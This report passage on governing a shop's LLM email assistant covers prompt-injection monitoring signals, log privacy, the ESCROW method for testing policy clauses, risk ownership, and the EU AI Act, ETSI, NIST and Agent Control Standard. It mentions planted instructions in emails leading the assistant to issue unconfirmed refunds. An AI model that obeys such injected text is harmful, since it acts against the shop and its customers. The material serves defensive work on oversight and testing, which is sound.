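The last row has no requirement because the shop has never written down how much work one email is allowed to cause. Whoever received an alert would have no rule for deciding whether to act. Choosing signals can reveal missing requirements like this one before anything goes wrong.

This is a position paper without experiments, so it doesn't show how many attacks the signals would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. A company that rents its model, like the shop, also can't collect some of the signals, because it can't inspect the model's internal activations or the provider's graphics memory. Zhang and colleagues call on cloud providers to offer controlled access to such information. To limit delay, they suggest running lightweight fixed checks on everything and using a language model only for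 risky or ambiguous cases.

A log can also record a decision that never took effect. An Internet-Draft published by the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, warns against using one label, such as "stopped", to cover deciding to stop an activity, sending the instruction, receiving it and carrying it out. (Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it is not a standard.) An entry in the shop's log that reads "refund blocked" shows only what the guardrail decided. The shop would need the payment provider's records to confirm that the money stayed in the account.

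### The privacy cost of the log

The first signal that Zhang and colleagues propose for direct prompt injection is the raw text of the prompt. To detect weak masking, they would compare each reply before and after removing personal details, so something has to handle the unmasked version. They recognise the danger, and describe a travel agent that books a flight correctly while its monitoring system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They propose measuring the share of sensitive fields that the software masks before storage, and watching who reads the logs. Their discussion of open challenges covers ambiguous language, delay and limited access to models, but not the conflict between keeping logs useful and keeping them private.

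The shop can reduce the conflict by keeping only the email text that a requirement needs. R5 needs the text behind each refund, because staff can't replay a refund without knowing what the model read. The shop receives about 10,000 emails a month and pays about 1,700 refunds. If it kept the text behind refunds for six months, this log would hold about 10,200 emails at any time, compared with about 120,000 if it kept every email for a year.

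For the remaining emails, it is usually enough to log a message number, a few counts and some hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. Hashing protects a home address less well than a help page, because someone could hash every address in a city and look for a match. The developers should therefore mix a secret key into any hash of personal data and store the key separately from the log.

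### Policy clauses that nothing exercises

A written policy also changes after release, and months can pass before anyone notices that the assistant ignores an amended clause. In *ESCROW*, Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find such clauses. They work at BMO, a Canadian bank, where an agent audits the financial documents submitted with mortgage applications. The agent follows more than 100 "skills", written procedures that a language model derived from 78 policy documents. Each skill links to the clause it came from.

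A language model looks for policy clauses whose expected behaviour isn't yet covered by any skill, and drafts a test case for each one. When the bank amends a policy, software compares the amendment with the skills to find clauses that the change has left without coverage. Reviewers' corrections and records of the agent's work also become test cases. Several copies of a model then diagnose the failures in separate batches and propose changes. Another copy takes the proposals that enough of them agree on and combines them into a revised set of skills.

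The revision reaches the agent only if it passes a test. For every category *c* of case, the new pass rate must satisfy:

new rate(*c*) ≥ (1 − ε) × old rate(*c*)

With ε set to 5%, a category that passed 80% of its cases may not fall below 76%, however much other categories improve. In one run, this rule excluded 4 of 9 candidates, although each had higher overall accuracy and lower cost than an accepted version.

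Shu and colleagues tested the results on 210 cases that the system had not learned from:

| Method | Routine cases | Cases prone to invented answers | Edge cases the policy doesn't cover | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in the prompt | 58.6% | 4.3% | 0% | 21.0% |
| Skills translated from the policies | 65.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 23.3% |
| The same skills, edited by experts | 71.4% | 65.7% | 42.9% | 60.0% |
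| AutoSkill, an earlier automatic method | 78.6% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 71.0% |
| ESCROW | 85.7% | 91.4% | 62.9% | 80.0% |

A case counted as passed if at least one of three runs was correct, so an agent that answers once would do worse. The results measure the whole method, so they don't show how much the search for unexercised clauses contributed. Translating the policies into skills barely helped by itself. Most of the improvement came after people or software corrected the skills, often to handle situations that the policies didn't cover and that a search starting from the clauses can't find.

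The researchers also ran four rounds of updates on successive batches of production cases. When the system retested cases it had already solved, its pass rate on all the cases so far stayed near 84%. Without those retests, the rate fell from 85.7% to 70.0% because later revisions undid earlier fixes. This is good evidence for keeping every past failure as a permanent test, though it comes from one bank's system.

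The shop could copy the method with little work by numbering the clauses of its returns policy and listing the tests that exercise each one. But a skill is still text that the model reads, so a clause with a passing test may be only a well-tested prompt rule. A 5% tolerance is also wrong for R2, which allows no failures. Each run of ESCROW starts from the latest version, so this tolerance alone would let a category lose 5% every time, or about 19% over four runs.

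### Who owns what

Four parties can change how well R3 works:

- The head of customer service writes the policy, with a lawyer's help. She decides what counts as legal advice and which errors the shop tolerates.
- An engineer sets the judge's threshold. He may move it as long as both error rates stay within her limits.
- The supplier of the judge's model controls when a new version appears and how long the old one remains available.
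- Whoever accepts the residual risk answers for the errors that remain. For R3 this is the head of customer service again, but for a costlier risk it might be a director.

The engineer's role causes the most trouble, because a threshold looks like a technical detail. Suppose the staff queue is long one Monday and he switches the judge from strict to lenient. The queue shrinks, but replies containing legal advice rise from 2 to 8 a month. That happens to be within the limit in R3. If it weren't, he would have accepted a risk on the shop's behalf without the authority to, and probably without realising it.

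A contract can require the supplier to announce updates, keep dated versions available and share its logs. It might also make the supplier pay for some losses. It can't make a leaked address private again, so somebody at the shop still has to accept that risk.

A risk acceptance should include a numerical limit, an end date and the events that cancel it. For the address tool, the head of customer service might write, "I accept up to two misdirected parcels a month until 31 March, or until the tool or its model changes." She also takes over R4, which had no owner. When the sales team asks to drop the confirmation step because it loses orders, she can now refuse, or agree and take responsibility for the consequences.

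### How buying a product becomes "met"

Suppose the shop buys a security gateway advertised as providing "prompt injection protection". The purchasing manager sees similar wording in R4 of the requirements table and enters "met". When an auditor asks for evidence, the shop provides the invoice and the supplier's certificate. Everyone has acted reasonably, but nobody has tested the assistant by sending it an email with a planted instruction. The gateway might be running in a mode that only records violations, or might never receive the gift messages.

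The table makes this mistake easy because anyone can mark a requirement "met". It would be safer to replace "met" with the date of the last test, the version tested and the result, such as "3 September, gateway 4.2, no unconfirmed refund in 300 attempts". Buying a product isn't enough to fill in such an entry, and readers can see that it is out of date when the gateway moves to version 4.3.

### What outside rules ask for

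Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 mainly requires controls, and other parts of the Act add technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The shop's assistant probably falls into neither group.

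EN 304 223, a voluntary standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to disposal. Organisations that follow it need documents, controls and some evidence of how their systems behave. They have to test systems before release, log what systems and users do, and revisit their threat model when they add or change a setting. They decide for themselves what error rates are acceptable.

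An overlay adapts NIST's SP 800-53 control catalogue to one kind of system. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, NIST plans overlays for generative, predictive and agentic AI. The overlays specify controls, and the catalogue also covers how to assess and monitor them. The work is unfinished. The discussion draft that NIST (2026) published in January deals with predictive AI, so it is of little use to the shop. In October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

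In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the **Agent Control Standard** as a donation. The standard's developers had published version 0.1.0 in May. (Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.) The standard defines hooks, which are points where an agent's software pauses before an action and sends the details to a separate "guardian". *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) explains that the guardian can permit, deny, change or defer the action, or ask about it. Fogel works for Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors.

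| Text | Document | Control | Evidence of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Under other articles | Yes | Test reports, under other articles |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes | Tests and logs, with no set error rate |
| NIST's overlays | Partly | Yes | Through the catalogue's assessment controls |
| Agent Control Standard | A declaration of the optional parts in use | Yes | Optional trace records |

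The Agent Control Standard comes closest to the shop's guardrails, since a hook could hold an address change until the customer confirms it. The hook only provides a place for a check, so the shop still has to write the rule. The standard's *Conformance Profiles* requires only a core set of features and makes trace events and stronger audit records optional. A product can therefore conform without producing the trace events that would help staff replay a refund. If the shop buys a conforming product, it should ask which optional parts the product supports, switch on the trace events and run its own test for R5.
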